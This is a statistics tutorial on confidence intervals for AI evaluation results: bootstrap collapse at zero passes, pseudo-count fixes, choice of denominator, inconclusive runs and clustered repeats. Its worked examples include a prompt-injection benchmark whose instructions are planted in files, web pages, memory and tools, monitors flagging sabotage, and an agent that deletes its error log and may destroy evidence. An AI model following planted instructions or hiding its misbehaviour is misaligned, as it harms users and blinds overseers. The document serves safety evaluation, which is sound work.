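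An interval is useful here for estimating how often the models would complete similar tasks, since their failure on the benchmark's own tasks is already certain. For 0 in 216, the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0% to 1.7%. A model that can complete 1% of such tasks would have an 11% chance of completing none of the 216. The bootstrap's interval of 0% to 0% does little harm in this case, since nobody would rely on a model that completes 1.7% of its tasks. In a test for sabotage, the same interval would hide a true rate of 1.7%, which could be a serious problem.

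SeeClick and UGround also have intervals that start at 0.00, even though they completed some tasks. SeeClick's rate of 1.40% matches three completions in 214 tasks. (All the nonzero completion rates fit 214 tasks rather than 216, but the upper limit for the other six models is still 1.7%.) A resample of those 214 results has a 4.9% chance of containing no completions, so the lower end is zero. The upper end under the binomial distribution is seven completions, or 3.27%, which matches the published figure. The exact interval for the same result is 0.3% to 4.0%.

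The bootstrap works well for the best model in the same table. GUI-Actor completed 43.46% of the tasks (93 of 214), and its published interval of 36.92% to 50.00% is close to the Wilson interval of 37.0% to 50.2%.

### Why the interval is narrow even when results vary

Bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow even when a sample contains a good mix of passes and failures. The results in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so their average squared distance from the sample average underestimates the true variance. The usual correction divides the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n, but the bootstrap effectively divides by n because it treats the sample as the whole population.

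Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the relation between the two variances: the bootstrap's is (n − 1)/n times the corrected one. Its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of

√((n − 1)/n)

The ratio of the bootstrap standard error to the corrected one, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, is 0.949 for ten cases, 0.975 for twenty and 0.995 for a hundred. For 3 passes in 10, the bootstrap standard error is 14.5 percentage points and the corrected one is 15.3.

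The percentile interval also does not account for the standard error being an estimate. For averages of measurements, the textbook remedy is the t distribution, which for ten results replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26. In Hesterberg's example, ten half-hours of television have an average of 9.21 minutes of commercials. The 95% percentile bootstrap interval is 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, about a fifth narrower than the t interval from the same data, which runs from 8.21 to 10.20.

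The problem is much worse with three results. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested language models on puzzles that require keeping exact track of a changing state, with three runs for each combination of model, task and condition. They decided against bootstrap intervals for the average of the three runs because the percentile bootstrap is degenerate at that size. Three different scores can produce only ten distinct resamples if order doesn't matter. The chance of drawing the lowest score all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of a 95% interval is the lowest score, and likewise the upper end is the highest.

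The "95% interval" from three runs is therefore the range of the three scores. If a run is equally likely to land above or below the true average, all three land on the same side a quarter of the time and the range misses the average, so the coverage is only 75%. Guo and colleagues reported standard deviations instead. For example, GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles in one set, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise, but it isn't presented as having 95% coverage.

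### What the other versions of the bootstrap correct

Statisticians have developed several versions of the bootstrap to fix particular weaknesses of the percentile interval.

The expanded percentile interval corrects the narrowness by using percentiles further out in the tails. For ten cases, Hesterberg's formula replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 0.9th and 99.1st. For 3 passes in 10, this raises the upper end of the interval from 60% to 70% and leaves the lower end at zero.

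The basic bootstrap interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, corrects the direction of the error by flipping the percentile interval around the observed rate. If some resamples have a rate 20 points above the observed rate, the observed rate may itself be 20 points above the true rate. For 3 in 10, the flip changes nothing because 0% and 60% are equally far from 30%. For 1 in 10, it turns an interval of 0% to 30% into −10% to 20%, which includes impossible negative rates.

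The bootstrap-t accounts for changes in the standard error from sample to sample. For each resample, it divides the difference between the resampled and observed pass rates by the resample's standard error, then uses percentiles of these ratios in place of 1.96. With few passes, a resample may contain none, which makes its standard error zero and its ratio minus infinity. If the observed result is 3 passes in 10, this happens in 2.8% of resamples. Since that is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile is also minus infinity, and the 95% interval has a lower limit of 1.9% and no upper limit.

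*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) tests a plain bootstrap and a studentized one, which uses the same idea as the bootstrap-t, on differences between the shares of several categories. Both had coverage well below the stated level when samples or shares were small. With a share of 1% and no more than 20 observations, coverage could be below 40%. But when the bootstrap was used to rank the categories, its coverage was above the stated level in every scenario.

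The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, adjusts which percentiles to use. One adjustment depends on the share of resamples that fall below the observed rate, which should be about half if there is no bias. The other depends on how skewed the data are, which the method estimates by leaving out one result at a time. For 3 in 10, 38% of resamples fall below 30%, and BCa uses roughly the 1st and 93rd percentiles, which gives an interval of 0% to 50%. But more than a quarter of the resamples have a rate of exactly 30%, and the choice of how to count these ties is arbitrary. If the software counts half of them as "below", the interval becomes 10% to 60%.

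None of these versions helps when there are no passes:

| Version | 3 passes in 10 | 0 passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0% to 60% | 0% to 0% |
| Expanded percentile | 0% to 70% | 0% to 0% |
| Basic | 0% to 60% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap-t | 1.9% to no limit | undefined |
| BCa | 0% to 50% | undefined |

The bootstrap variants all rearrange or rescale the same resamples, and if all ten results are failures, every resample contains only failures. The bootstrap-t then has to divide zero by zero, and so does BCa's adjustment for skew.

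### Adding one pass and one failure

Anglin proposes a simple fix called the pseudo-count bootstrap. The evaluator adds one invented pass and one invented failure to the data before running the usual percentile bootstrap. Agresti and Coull's shortcut for the Wald interval uses the same idea but adds two of each.

For 0 passes in 10, the augmented sample has 1 pass in 12. A resample of 12 contains no passes 35.2% of the time, at most two 92.8% of the time and at most three 98.6% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 3 passes in 12, or 0% to 25%. For 3 passes in 10, the interval is 8.3% to 58.3%, which no longer includes zero and is close to the Wilson interval of 10.8% to 60.3%.

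Anglin studied how well language models and other classifiers sort texts into categories. The simulations compared the percentile, BCa and pseudo-count bootstraps with the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals. They used samples of 10 to 250 independent cases, true rates from 50% to 95%, and 2,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval.

The percentile bootstrap did about as badly as Wald. At a true rate of 95%, its simulated coverage was 38.1% with ten cases and 66% with twenty, compared with 40.1% and 66% for Wald. The differences are probably simulation noise, because the exact coverage is the same for both methods, at 40.0% with ten cases and 63.9% with twenty. The results are the same for a true rate of 5%, with passes and failures swapped.

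The formula intervals had much better coverage. Clopper-Pearson's was always at least 95%, apart from dips that look like simulation noise, and Agresti-Coull's never fell below 92.5%. Wilson's lowest was 89%, with eleven cases and a true rate of 95%. BCa improved on the percentile bootstrap but still had problems with fewer than 50 cases at a true rate of 90%, and with fewer than 75 at 95%. The pseudo-count bootstrap had acceptable coverage at every size and rate tested, and its intervals were narrower than BCa's.

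Anglin also found that when the percentile bootstrap interval missed a high true rate, it usually lay entirely above that rate, making the classifier look better than it was. For a rare incident, the equivalent error is an interval entirely below the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. Adding two passes and two failures instead of one of each tended to overcorrect.

When a test has 0 passes in n cases, the pseudo-count bootstrap's upper limit comes entirely from the invented pass and is always 3/(n + 2). This is slightly below the rule of three's one-sided 95% bound of 3/n, so it is a little too low for a two-sided 95% interval, which should have only a 2.5% chance of missing on that side. With ten cases and a true rate of 26%, the test would produce no passes 4.9% of the time, and the interval would then miss the true rate because its upper limit would be 25%. An evaluator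 who needs a guaranteed upper limit should use the exact interval, which runs up to 30.8% for 0 passes in 10 cases.

It also matters whether the extra cases are added to the data or to each resample. Wang and colleagues tested a bootstrap that applies Wilson's pull towards one half to the rate in every resample. With ten cases and a 95% level, no resampled rate can then be below 13.9% or above 86.1%, so the interval always misses a true rate outside that range. A higher confidence level strengthens the pull, and coverage averaged over all true rates fell from 66% at the 95% level to 57% at the 99% level.

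### Scores that have no formula

There is little reason to use the bootstrap for a plain pass rate from independent cases. It works well enough when there are many cases and the rate is moderate. For 30 passes in 100, for example, the percentile bootstrap gives 21% to 39% and Wilson gives 21.9% to 39.6%. But the Wilson and exact intervals also work when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

The bootstrap is more useful for scores that aren't simple proportions. MedSPOT measures whole-task completion and also the share of steps that a model gets right before its first mistake. The number of steps varies between tasks, and a mistake ends the task, so the binomial formulas don't apply to the step score, but resampling whole tasks still gives an interval. Qwen2-VL, one of the models that completed no tasks, got 1.83% of steps right, with an interval of 0.47% to 3.60%.

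Another example is the F1 score, a common measure for classifiers. Suppose a monitor reads 50 transcripts of an agent's work, five of which contain sabotage. It flags six transcripts, and four of those are real cases. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 4 in 6, and its recall (the share of real cases that it catches) is 4 in 5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

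This monitor's F1 is 0.73. The score depends only on the four hits, two false alarms and one missed case. The other 43 transcripts, which the monitor correctly did not flag, don't affect it.

Anglin tested bootstrap intervals for F1 with samples of 30 to 500 texts. On average, 10% of the texts belonged to the category of interest. The percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 texts, and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. The pseudo-count version adds one hit, one false alarm, one missed case and one correctly ignored text, and its coverage was almost always at the 95% level.

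At small sizes those additions have a large influence on the result. They lower the monitor's F1 from 0.73 to 0.67, because three of the four invented transcripts count towards a score that rested on only seven real ones. A perfect monitor with five hits and no errors would get a percentile bootstrap interval of exactly 1 to 1, the same collapse as with a pass rate. (A resample that happens to include none of the five has no F1 score at all.)

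## Which cases belong in the denominator?

The denominator for recall is the number of actual cases, so the monitor that caught four of the five cases of sabotage in 50 transcripts had a recall of 4 in 5. The denominator is less obvious for the rate at which an agent misbehaves, because in some runs the agent never has a chance to misbehave and others end without a usable record. An evaluator can divide by all scheduled runs, by the conclusive runs, or by only the runs in which the behaviour could occur, and the resulting rates can differ by more than ten percentage points.

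### One set of runs, three rates

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) report counts for their safety benchmark that are detailed enough to compute all three. Each of the benchmark's 328 cases is an ordinary office task, such as compiling a staff manual, with a malicious instruction planted in one place: the user's message, a file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's stored memory or a connected tool. In July 2026 they tested 20 agents, pairing each of five language models with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and permissions). Every agent attempted every case once, giving 6,560 runs.

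For each case, Zhou and colleagues decided in advance which "unsafe signals" to look for, such as protected personnel data appearing in the manual. They then sorted the runs into five states. The last column gives the counts for one agent, the model Qwen3.7-Plus in the OpenClaw harness.

| State | Meaning | All agents | OpenClaw with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | At least one unsafe signal occurred | 4,461 | 152 |
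| Explicit defence | No signal, and the agent recognised the risk and acted against it | 356 | 34 |
| Exposed and safe | No signal, although the agent met the planted instruction | 1,072 | 76 |
| Exposure unconfirmed | No signal, and no evidence that the agent met the instruction | 543 | 57 |
| Inconclusive | No signal, but missing records or a failed run prevented a verdict | 128 | 9 |

They define three safety rates from these states:

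Attack success rate = unsafe / all runs

Conditional attack success rate = unsafe / (unsafe + explicit defence + exposed and safe)

Safe-handling rate = (explicit defence + exposed and safe) / (all runs − inconclusive)

For OpenClaw with Qwen, the attack success rate is 152/328 (46.3%), the conditional rate is 152/262 (58.0%), and the safe-handling rate is 110/319 (34.5%). The conditional and safe-handling rates don't add up to 100% because their denominators differ.

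The same model in another harness, Claude Code, also had 152 unsafe runs, so any difference between the two agents' unsafe rates comes from the denominator.

| Denominator | OpenClaw with Qwen | Claude Code with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All scheduled runs | 152/328 = 46.3% | 152/328 = 46.3% |
| Conclusive runs | 152/319 = 47.6% | 152/306 = 49.7% |
| Conditional denominator | 152/262 = 58.0% | 152/250 = 60.8% |

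Claude Code looks 2.8 points worse than OpenClaw on the conditional rate, mainly because it had 22 inconclusive runs and OpenClaw had nine. A reader who saw only this rate might conclude that OpenClaw is the safer harness for this model, when it may only have had fewer technical failures.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Across all agents, instructions planted in the user's message led to unsafe behaviour in 73.2% of runs, and those planted in web pages did so in 63.0%. On the conditional rate, web pages are slightly worse, at 78.3% against 76.5%. The order changes because a planted message reaches the agent almost every time, but the agent may never open the web page. The conditional denominator therefore keeps 1,052 of the 1,100 message runs but only 1,111 of the 1,380 web-page runs.

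The all-run rate better indicates how often an attack of this kind would succeed in use, while the conditional rate is meant to measure how vulnerable an agent is once it encounters the attack. But the agent's behaviour partly determines whether it encounters the attack. In 489 of the 543 runs with unconfirmed exposure, the agent bypassed the place where the instruction was planted. If an agent avoids unfamiliar web pages, the conditional rate does not count this in its favour unless the record shows that it did so because of the risk.

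The conditional rate also includes every unsafe run in its denominator, but includes a safe run only if there is evidence of exposure or of a defence. Missing evidence can therefore exclude only safe runs, which raises the rate. The effect is small here. Adding the 54 safe runs for which evidence about exposure was unavailable would lower the overall conditional rate from 75.8% to 75.1%.

### 281 patches, of which 59 could have failed

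Exposure can be a problem even when nothing goes wrong in any run. In the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, agents repair real software by submitting patches (sets of code changes), which automated tests accept or reject. Running the tests without network access blocks routes that agents have used to fetch existing solutions, but it can also make a good patch fail because the tests cannot download a software package the patch needs.

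Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested how often the benchmark's offline option rejects patches that the official tests had accepted. They preregistered their analysis and the hypothesis that the option rejects at least 3% of such patches, though they predicted that the hypothesis would fail. They would count it as supported only if the observed rate was at least 3%, the one-sided 95% lower bound was above 1%, and there were rejections on at least five tasks. They also required at least 200 usable patches from at least two models.

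Each patch ran three times in each of three settings. The baseline setting supplied a local copy of the packages that the patch would normally download. The offline setting did not, and the restored setting put the patch's own packages back. A rejection counted only if the patch failed all three offline runs, passed all three restored runs and left a network error in the logs.

The study drew 312 accepted patches from 120 tasks, and 281 were usable. The offline option rejected none of them, so the result did not support the hypothesis.

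For 222 of the 281 patches, though, the three settings were identical. These patches were in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, where the study's baseline supplied no extra packages. Only the 59 patches in the Go language, on 25 tasks, faced a changed setting. The zero-event formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives very different one-sided 95% upper bounds depending on which cases go into n:

| Cases counted, none rejected | n | One-sided 95% upper bound |
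|---|---|---|
| All usable patches | 281 | 1.06% |
| Exposed patches | 59 | 4.95% |
| Tasks with exposed patches | 25 | 11.29% |

The 281 patches are a reasonable denominator for a claim about benchmarks with the same mix of languages. But anyone who grades Go patches offline needs the bound for exposed patches, which is 4.95% and so doesn't exclude a rejection rate of 3%. If the true rate among exposed patches were 3%, there would still be a 17% chance of no rejections in 59 independent patches. The registered hypothesis concerned all usable patches, so a 3% rate would have required about nine rejections among the 59 exposed patches, or roughly one in seven.

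The 4.95% bound also assumes that the patches are independent. Up to four patches came from the same task, and these may well need the same packages. If patches from the same task always succeed or fail together, the study has only 25 independent cases. The corresponding bound, 11.29%, applies to a slightly different quantity, the share of tasks with at least one rejected patch.

Ruling out a 3% rejection rate would take 99 independent exposed patches without a rejection, which gives an upper bound of 2.98%; with 98, the bound is 3.01%. This was impossible if each task counts once, because the pool from which Ding and colleagues drew their sample had only 91 Go tasks. Even if all 91 had been usable and none had produced a rejection, the bound would have been 3.24%. Running the same tasks more often would not have helped. Ding and colleagues advise future auditors to sample exposed cases directly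 and to check beforehand that there are enough of them.

Before collecting data, Ding and colleagues had simulated the chance that their three conditions would all hold, assuming that no patches dropped out:

| True rejection rate | Rejections independent | Rejections clustered by task |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

If the true rate were exactly 3%, the test would therefore miss the effect 52% to 60% of the time. This is expected because the observed rate has to reach the same 3%, and about half of all samples fall below the true rate. A failed test alone is weak evidence about whether the true rate is 3%. The count of zero is stronger evidence, because the test would also have failed with one or two rejections, but it is strong only for the mixture of languages.

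Ding and colleagues then tested the 63 remaining Go tasks under a stricter rule that counted any failed offline run as a rejection. Two of 146 patches failed one offline run each. Both logs showed a crash that had also occurred with the benchmark's reference solution in the baseline setting, where the packages were available. Their plan required every reference solution to pass every baseline run, so they reported this extension as inconclusive.

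Offline grading can reject good patches. In a preliminary stage, Ding and colleagues chose 11 Go tasks whose reference solutions change the required packages, and they graded patches offline with only the reference solution's packages available. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 accepted patches failed, and all six passed once their own packages were added. Because the tasks were chosen for their exposure to this problem, the 40% failure rate does not estimate how common such rejections are.

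### When the denominator changes between resamples

The denominator of a rate among exposed runs would vary if the evaluation were repeated. The bootstrap can include this variation by resampling from all runs, exposed or not. Zhou and colleagues' 328 cases are variants of 76 source tasks, so for the conditional attack success rate they drew 76 tasks with replacement and kept all the runs belonging to each. In each resample, they divided the number of unsafe runs by the number of runs that qualified for the conditional denominator. After 5,000 repetitions, the two-sided 95% interval around the overall rate of 75.8% was 72.1% to 79.5%. Keeping the original denominator of 5,889 in every resample would have made changes in the number of exposed runs look like changes in the rate.

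This works well with thousands of exposed runs but breaks down with very few. Suppose an evaluation has 500 runs and only two are decisive. The chance that a resample contains neither is

(1 − 2/500)⁵⁰⁰ = 13.5%

The chance that a resample contains no decisive cases is about e⁻ᵐ for a large sample with m decisive cases, as with resamples that contain no passes. For m = 2, the chance is 13.0% with 50 runs, and adding more runs without a decisive case can raise it only to about 13.5%.

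A resample with no decisive cases is empty and gives a rate of zero divided by zero. The usual remedy is to drop it, as Anglin did in simulations of classifier performance. This is harmless with plenty of positive cases because empty resamples are rare. With two decisive cases, the middle 95% of the surviving resamples is only about 82% of all resamples drawn. The survivors also contain 2.3 decisive cases on average instead of two, so they make the data look slightly more informative than they are.

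Suppose both decisive runs were unsafe. If the evaluator drops the empty resamples, which contain no decisive runs, every remaining resample has a rate of 100%, so the interval is 100% to 100%. Dropping them removes the only sign of how little data there was. If the evaluator instead keeps them and treats each as compatible with any rate, the interval is 0% to 100%. This happens with up to three decisive runs, because more than 2.5% of resamples are then empty. Scoring the empty resamples as zero is no better, because it pulls the lower end down to 0% for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

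An exact interval with the decisive cases as the sample size avoids the problem. For two unsafe runs out of two, the two-sided 95% interval is 15.8% to 100%. Anglin makes the same point about planning a recall test, where the sample size is the number of positive cases. With the pseudo-count bootstrap, estimating a recall of about 90% to within 5 points takes 138 positive cases for a two-sided 95% interval. If one text in ten is positive, the evaluator has to label about 1,380 texts.

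Dropping undefined rates can change the estimate as well as the interval. To isolate the effect of where an instruction is planted, Zhou and colleagues compared cases with the same source task, persuasion technique and intended harm. They tested 20 agents on 32 such sets, with one run per location, which gives 640 comparisons. The attack success rate differed between locations by an average of 40.6 percentage points. With single runs, each difference is either 0 or 100 points, so the locations must have disagreed in 260 of the 640 comparisons.

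When Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the conditional rate, 169 comparisons had at least one location with an empty denominator. Leaving these out lowered the average difference to 30.8 points. With one run per location, the conditional and all-run rates are equal wherever both exist, so the whole drop comes from the omitted comparisons. Many of these presumably compared an instruction that the agent never encountered with one that it followed. Zhou and colleagues used the all-run rate for their main result.

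### Why inconclusive runs can't simply be dropped

Leaving out inconclusive runs is harmless if they would have turned out like the rest. Let u be the share of runs that are inconclusive. The error from dropping them is then

rate among conclusive runs − rate among all runs = u × (rate among conclusive runs − rate among inconclusive runs)

If an agent misbehaves in 5% of conclusive runs and one run in ten is inconclusive, the overall rate depends on what happened in the inconclusive runs. It is 5% if the agent misbehaved at the same rate in those runs, but 9.5% if it misbehaved in half of them. A higher rate in inconclusive runs is plausible because an agent that deletes files may also delete the evidence, and one that tampers with its environment may crash it.

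In AgentS4D, only 9% of inconclusive runs completed the office task, compared with 97% of unsafe runs and 91% of safe ones. In most of the inconclusive runs, the system had failed to export the agent's output. Under the verdict rule, a run with an unsafe signal counts as unsafe even if other records are missing, but a run without one counts as safe only if its record is complete enough. Lost records are therefore more likely to remove a safe run than an unsafe one, which inflates the unsafe rate among conclusive runs. The all-run rate errs low because it keeps inconclusive runs in the denominator and counts none of them as unsafe.

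Outcomes can also be more likely to go missing in harder cases. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested "gates", models that decide whether a banking agent may carry out a proposed action. In 40 requests, the gate had to judge a customer referral without knowing the current date, and the right answer was to ask for a review. One gate approved 20 requests, asked for a review in three, and reached its output limit without a usable answer in the other 17. Its success rate is 3 in 23, or 13%, among usable answers. Across all 40 requests, the rate could be anywhere from 3 in 40, if every missing answer would have been wrong, to 20 in 40, if every one would have been right.

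Some cases never reach the model. In the main banking experiment, this gate returned 656 answers, of which 644 (98.2%) were valid decisions. But it had 916 proposed actions to judge, and a size limit blocked 259 of them from reaching it. Its valid decisions covered only 70.3% of the proposed actions.

### Counting the unknown outcomes both ways

Without knowing why outcomes are missing, an evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest rates they allow. With s passes and u unknown outcomes among N cases, the lower bound counts every unknown as a failure and the upper bound counts every unknown as a pass:

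s/N to (s + u)/N

In the earlier invented example, an agent came across its error log in 40 runs, deleted it in three and crashed in ten. The rate among the 30 decisive runs is 10%, and the worst-case bounds are 3/40 and 13/40, or 7.5% and 32.5%. Another useful check is how many unknown outcomes would have to be deletions to change a conclusion. A claim that the agent deletes the log less than 20% of the time would be false if the agent would have deleted it in five of the ten crashed runs.

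Khatchadourian's main experiment shows how such bounds can make a comparison usable. Three systems each attempted 90 simulated customer-service tasks three times, for 270 attempts per system. One system applied only structural checks to proposed actions. Another added a generative gate, in which a language model writes out its decision, and the third used a typed-choice gate, which picks a category and gives probabilities.

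| System | Completed | Unknown | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 | 10 | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| Generative gate | 81 | 7 | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Typed-choice gate | 70 | 7 | 25.9% | 28.5% |

The planned test comparing the two gates required a known outcome for all six attempts at every task. Khatchadourian did not run it because 14 outcomes, spread across 13 of the 90 tasks, were unknown. On the 77 tasks with all six outcomes known, the typed-choice system's completion rate was 3.0 points lower on average, with a two-sided 95% bootstrap interval from 7.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Restricting the comparison to these tasks discards the 64 known outcomes on the other 13.

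The worst-case bounds use every attempt. If all seven unknown typed-choice attempts had succeeded and all seven unknown generative ones had failed, the totals would be 77 and 81. In the opposite case they would be 70 and 88. The typed-choice system therefore completed between 1.5 and 6.7 percentage points fewer attempts, whatever the missing outcomes were. (It was not necessarily the less safe system, since a gate may lower completion by rightly blocking an action.)

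The bootstrap interval includes zero and the worst-case bounds don't, but they reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but uses only the complete ones. The bounds cover all the attempts Khatchadourian scheduled but account only for the missing outcomes, so they can't show on their own that the generative system would do better on new tasks.

Unknown outcomes can also leave it unclear which system did better. In a smaller experiment, the agent had to search for the bank's documents itself. The typed-choice system completed 9 of 60 attempts, with five unknown, and the generative system completed 8 of 60, with three unknown. Depending on the unknown outcomes, the generative system could be ahead by as much as 3.3 points or the typed-choice system by as much as 10. A limit on request size caused 18 of the 21 unknown outcomes across the three systems,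 so the attempts with unknown outcomes were mostly those with the longest inputs.

Generalizing beyond the scheduled runs requires allowing for both missing outcomes and sampling error. A cautious interval takes its lower confidence limit with every unknown counted as a failure and its upper limit with every unknown counted as a pass. For the agent that deletes its log, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limits are 1.6% (from 3 passes in 40) and 49% (from 13 passes in 40). Ignoring the crashed runs gives an interval of 2.1% to 26.5%.

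Ding and colleagues did the same for their Go patches. They had drawn 59 usable patches and 13 that they could not evaluate. Some of the 13 may have been the cases they were looking for, because a patch whose packages were missing from the local copy could fail the baseline runs and drop out of the study. Counting all 13 as rejections raises the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rejection rate from 4.95% to 27.17%.

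## Do repeated runs make up for having few tasks?

Counting patches from the same task as one case, instead of as separate cases, more than doubled the upper bound for the 59 Go patches. In most benchmarks that repeat their tasks, results from the same task are related but not identical, and the within-task correlation measures how closely they agree.

### What a second run of the same task adds

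The within-task correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks have the same pass rate and 1 if each task either always passes or always fails. If half of all runs pass and ρ is 0.48, two runs of the same task agree 74% of the time, compared with 50% for runs of different tasks.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of T tasks m times, and the average pass rate is p. A single result has a variance of p(1 − p). A share ρ of this lies between tasks, and the rest lies between runs of the same task. Averaging over T tasks divides both parts by T, but repeating the tasks divides only the second part by m. The variance of the overall pass rate is therefore

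p(1 − p)/T × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

which can also be written as

p(1 − p)/(Tm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for Tm independent runs. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate.

One realistic value for the correlation is 0.48, which *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports from a pilot that ran 40 of its 44 tasks 30 times each. The tasks are office work in mock versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. With the same correlation, a benchmark with 11 tasks and ten runs per task would have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.48 = 5.32, so its 110 runs would be worth about 21 independent ones.

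| Runs per task | Total runs on 11 tasks | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 55 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 110 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 22.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 22.9 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed T/ρ, which is about 23 here. Running each task a second time raises it by nearly four, while going from ten runs per task to a hundred raises it by two. If the evaluator instead spread the 110 runs over 55 tasks, with two runs each, the effective sample size would be 74.

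The correlation between runs depends on what the evaluator scores. To check their pilot's reliability, Li and colleagues split each task's runs into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed across tasks. Using the Spearman–Brown formula to convert their figures to correlations between single runs gives about 0.59 for completing ordinary tasks, 0.47 for completing safety tasks without a violation, and 0.35 for unsafe actions. With 11 tasks and ten runs each, those values correspond to effective sample sizes of about 17, 21 and 27.

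Li and colleagues justified using five runs per task in their main experiment by citing the reliability figures, all at least 0.84. But those figures are for ten runs, and the same formula gives 0.87, 0.81 and 0.73 for five. High reliability also means only that the runs rank the tasks consistently. Reliability rises with ρ, and the higher ρ is, the less further repeats help in estimating how a model would do on other tasks.

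### When repeats do help

If a claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, differences between tasks no longer add error. The variance is then (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(Tm), which keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds runs.

With 11 tasks, ten runs per task, an average pass rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task, the standard error of the average pass rate is 3.4 percentage points when estimating performance on those 11 tasks, and 11.0 points when estimating performance on similar tasks in general. A thousand runs per task would lower the first standard error to 0.3 points, but the second only to 10.5.

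Repeated runs are useful when a claim is about specific tasks. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new safeguard lowers the rate of sabotage in one scenario that previously caused trouble, and a hundred runs of that scenario will measure this well. Repeats also help when tasks differ little in difficulty. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task, 110 runs on 11 tasks give about as much information as 58 independent runs.

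Miller works through a case between these two. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, the correlation between repeated answers to the same question is one third. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and computing the standard error from those averages, because pooling all the answers would treat repeats as new questions.

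Lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, is not a reliable substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example of true/false questions, a temperature of zero makes the model answer each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from one answer per question is no more precise than before, and repeating questions no longer helps. Lowering the temperature may also make the model behave differently from the one people use.

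### A standard error that allows for clusters

The design effect in its simple form needs a value for ρ and the same number of runs for each task. A clustered standard error needs neither. A cluster is a group of results that tend to agree because they share a source, such as runs of one task or questions about one passage of text. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

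SE = √(ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here n is the total number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different results i and j within a cluster. If two results in a cluster are both above the average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and raises the standard error. If results within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel.

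In the earlier example of 40 runs on each of five tasks, the model always passed three tasks and always failed two. The ordinary standard error for 120 passes in 200 runs is 3.5 points. The clustered standard error is 21.9 points, the same as the ordinary formula gives for three passes in five cases.

The effect is smaller in real benchmarks but can still be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives the design effect, so about nine DROP questions gave as much information as one independent question. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

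### What to resample

The bootstrap can also allow for clusters if the evaluator resamples the right unit. The table gives the typical standard error from each of four resampling schemes, using the same example of 11 tasks with ten runs each, a 50% pass rate and a correlation of 0.48.

| Resampling scheme | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Runs within each task, keeping all 11 tasks | 3.3 |
| All 110 runs, ignoring tasks | 4.7 |
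| Whole tasks, each with its ten runs | 10.5 |
| Tasks first, then runs within each drawn task | 11.0 |

The correct values are 3.4 points for the narrow claim about these exact tasks and 11.0 points for the broad claim about tasks like them. Resampling runs within tasks comes close for the narrow claim, and the last two schemes suit the broad one. Ignoring which task each run came from overstates the uncertainty for the narrow claim and greatly understates it for the broad one.

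Li and colleagues computed intervals by resampling whole tasks, using each task's average pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6, with full instructions, completed 63% of its runs on the 20 ordinary tasks, with a 95% interval of 42% to 82%. A Wilson interval that treated the 100 runs as independent would be 53% to 72%. The published interval is about as wide as one from 22 independent runs, so running each task five times added very little precision over running it once.

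Resampling tasks doesn't prevent the collapse that occurs when every result is the same. Without instructions for using the services, five of the six models in one harness had an unsafe-action rate of 0%, with a published interval of 0% to 0%. The rate rests on 24 safety tasks with five runs each. Treating those 120 runs as independent gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.5%, while counting each task once gives 11.7%. (Few of these runs tested the models' restraint anyway, since many agents gave up before finding the tools.)

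The hierarchical bootstrap, the last scheme in the table, resamples tasks and then the runs within each task. This counts some of the randomness between runs twice, because the observed task averages already contain it and resampling the runs adds more. With ten runs per task, the excess happens to offset the bootstrap's usual tendency to produce intervals that are too narrow. With two or three runs per task, the excess outweighs that tendency, and the standard error is about 4% too high.

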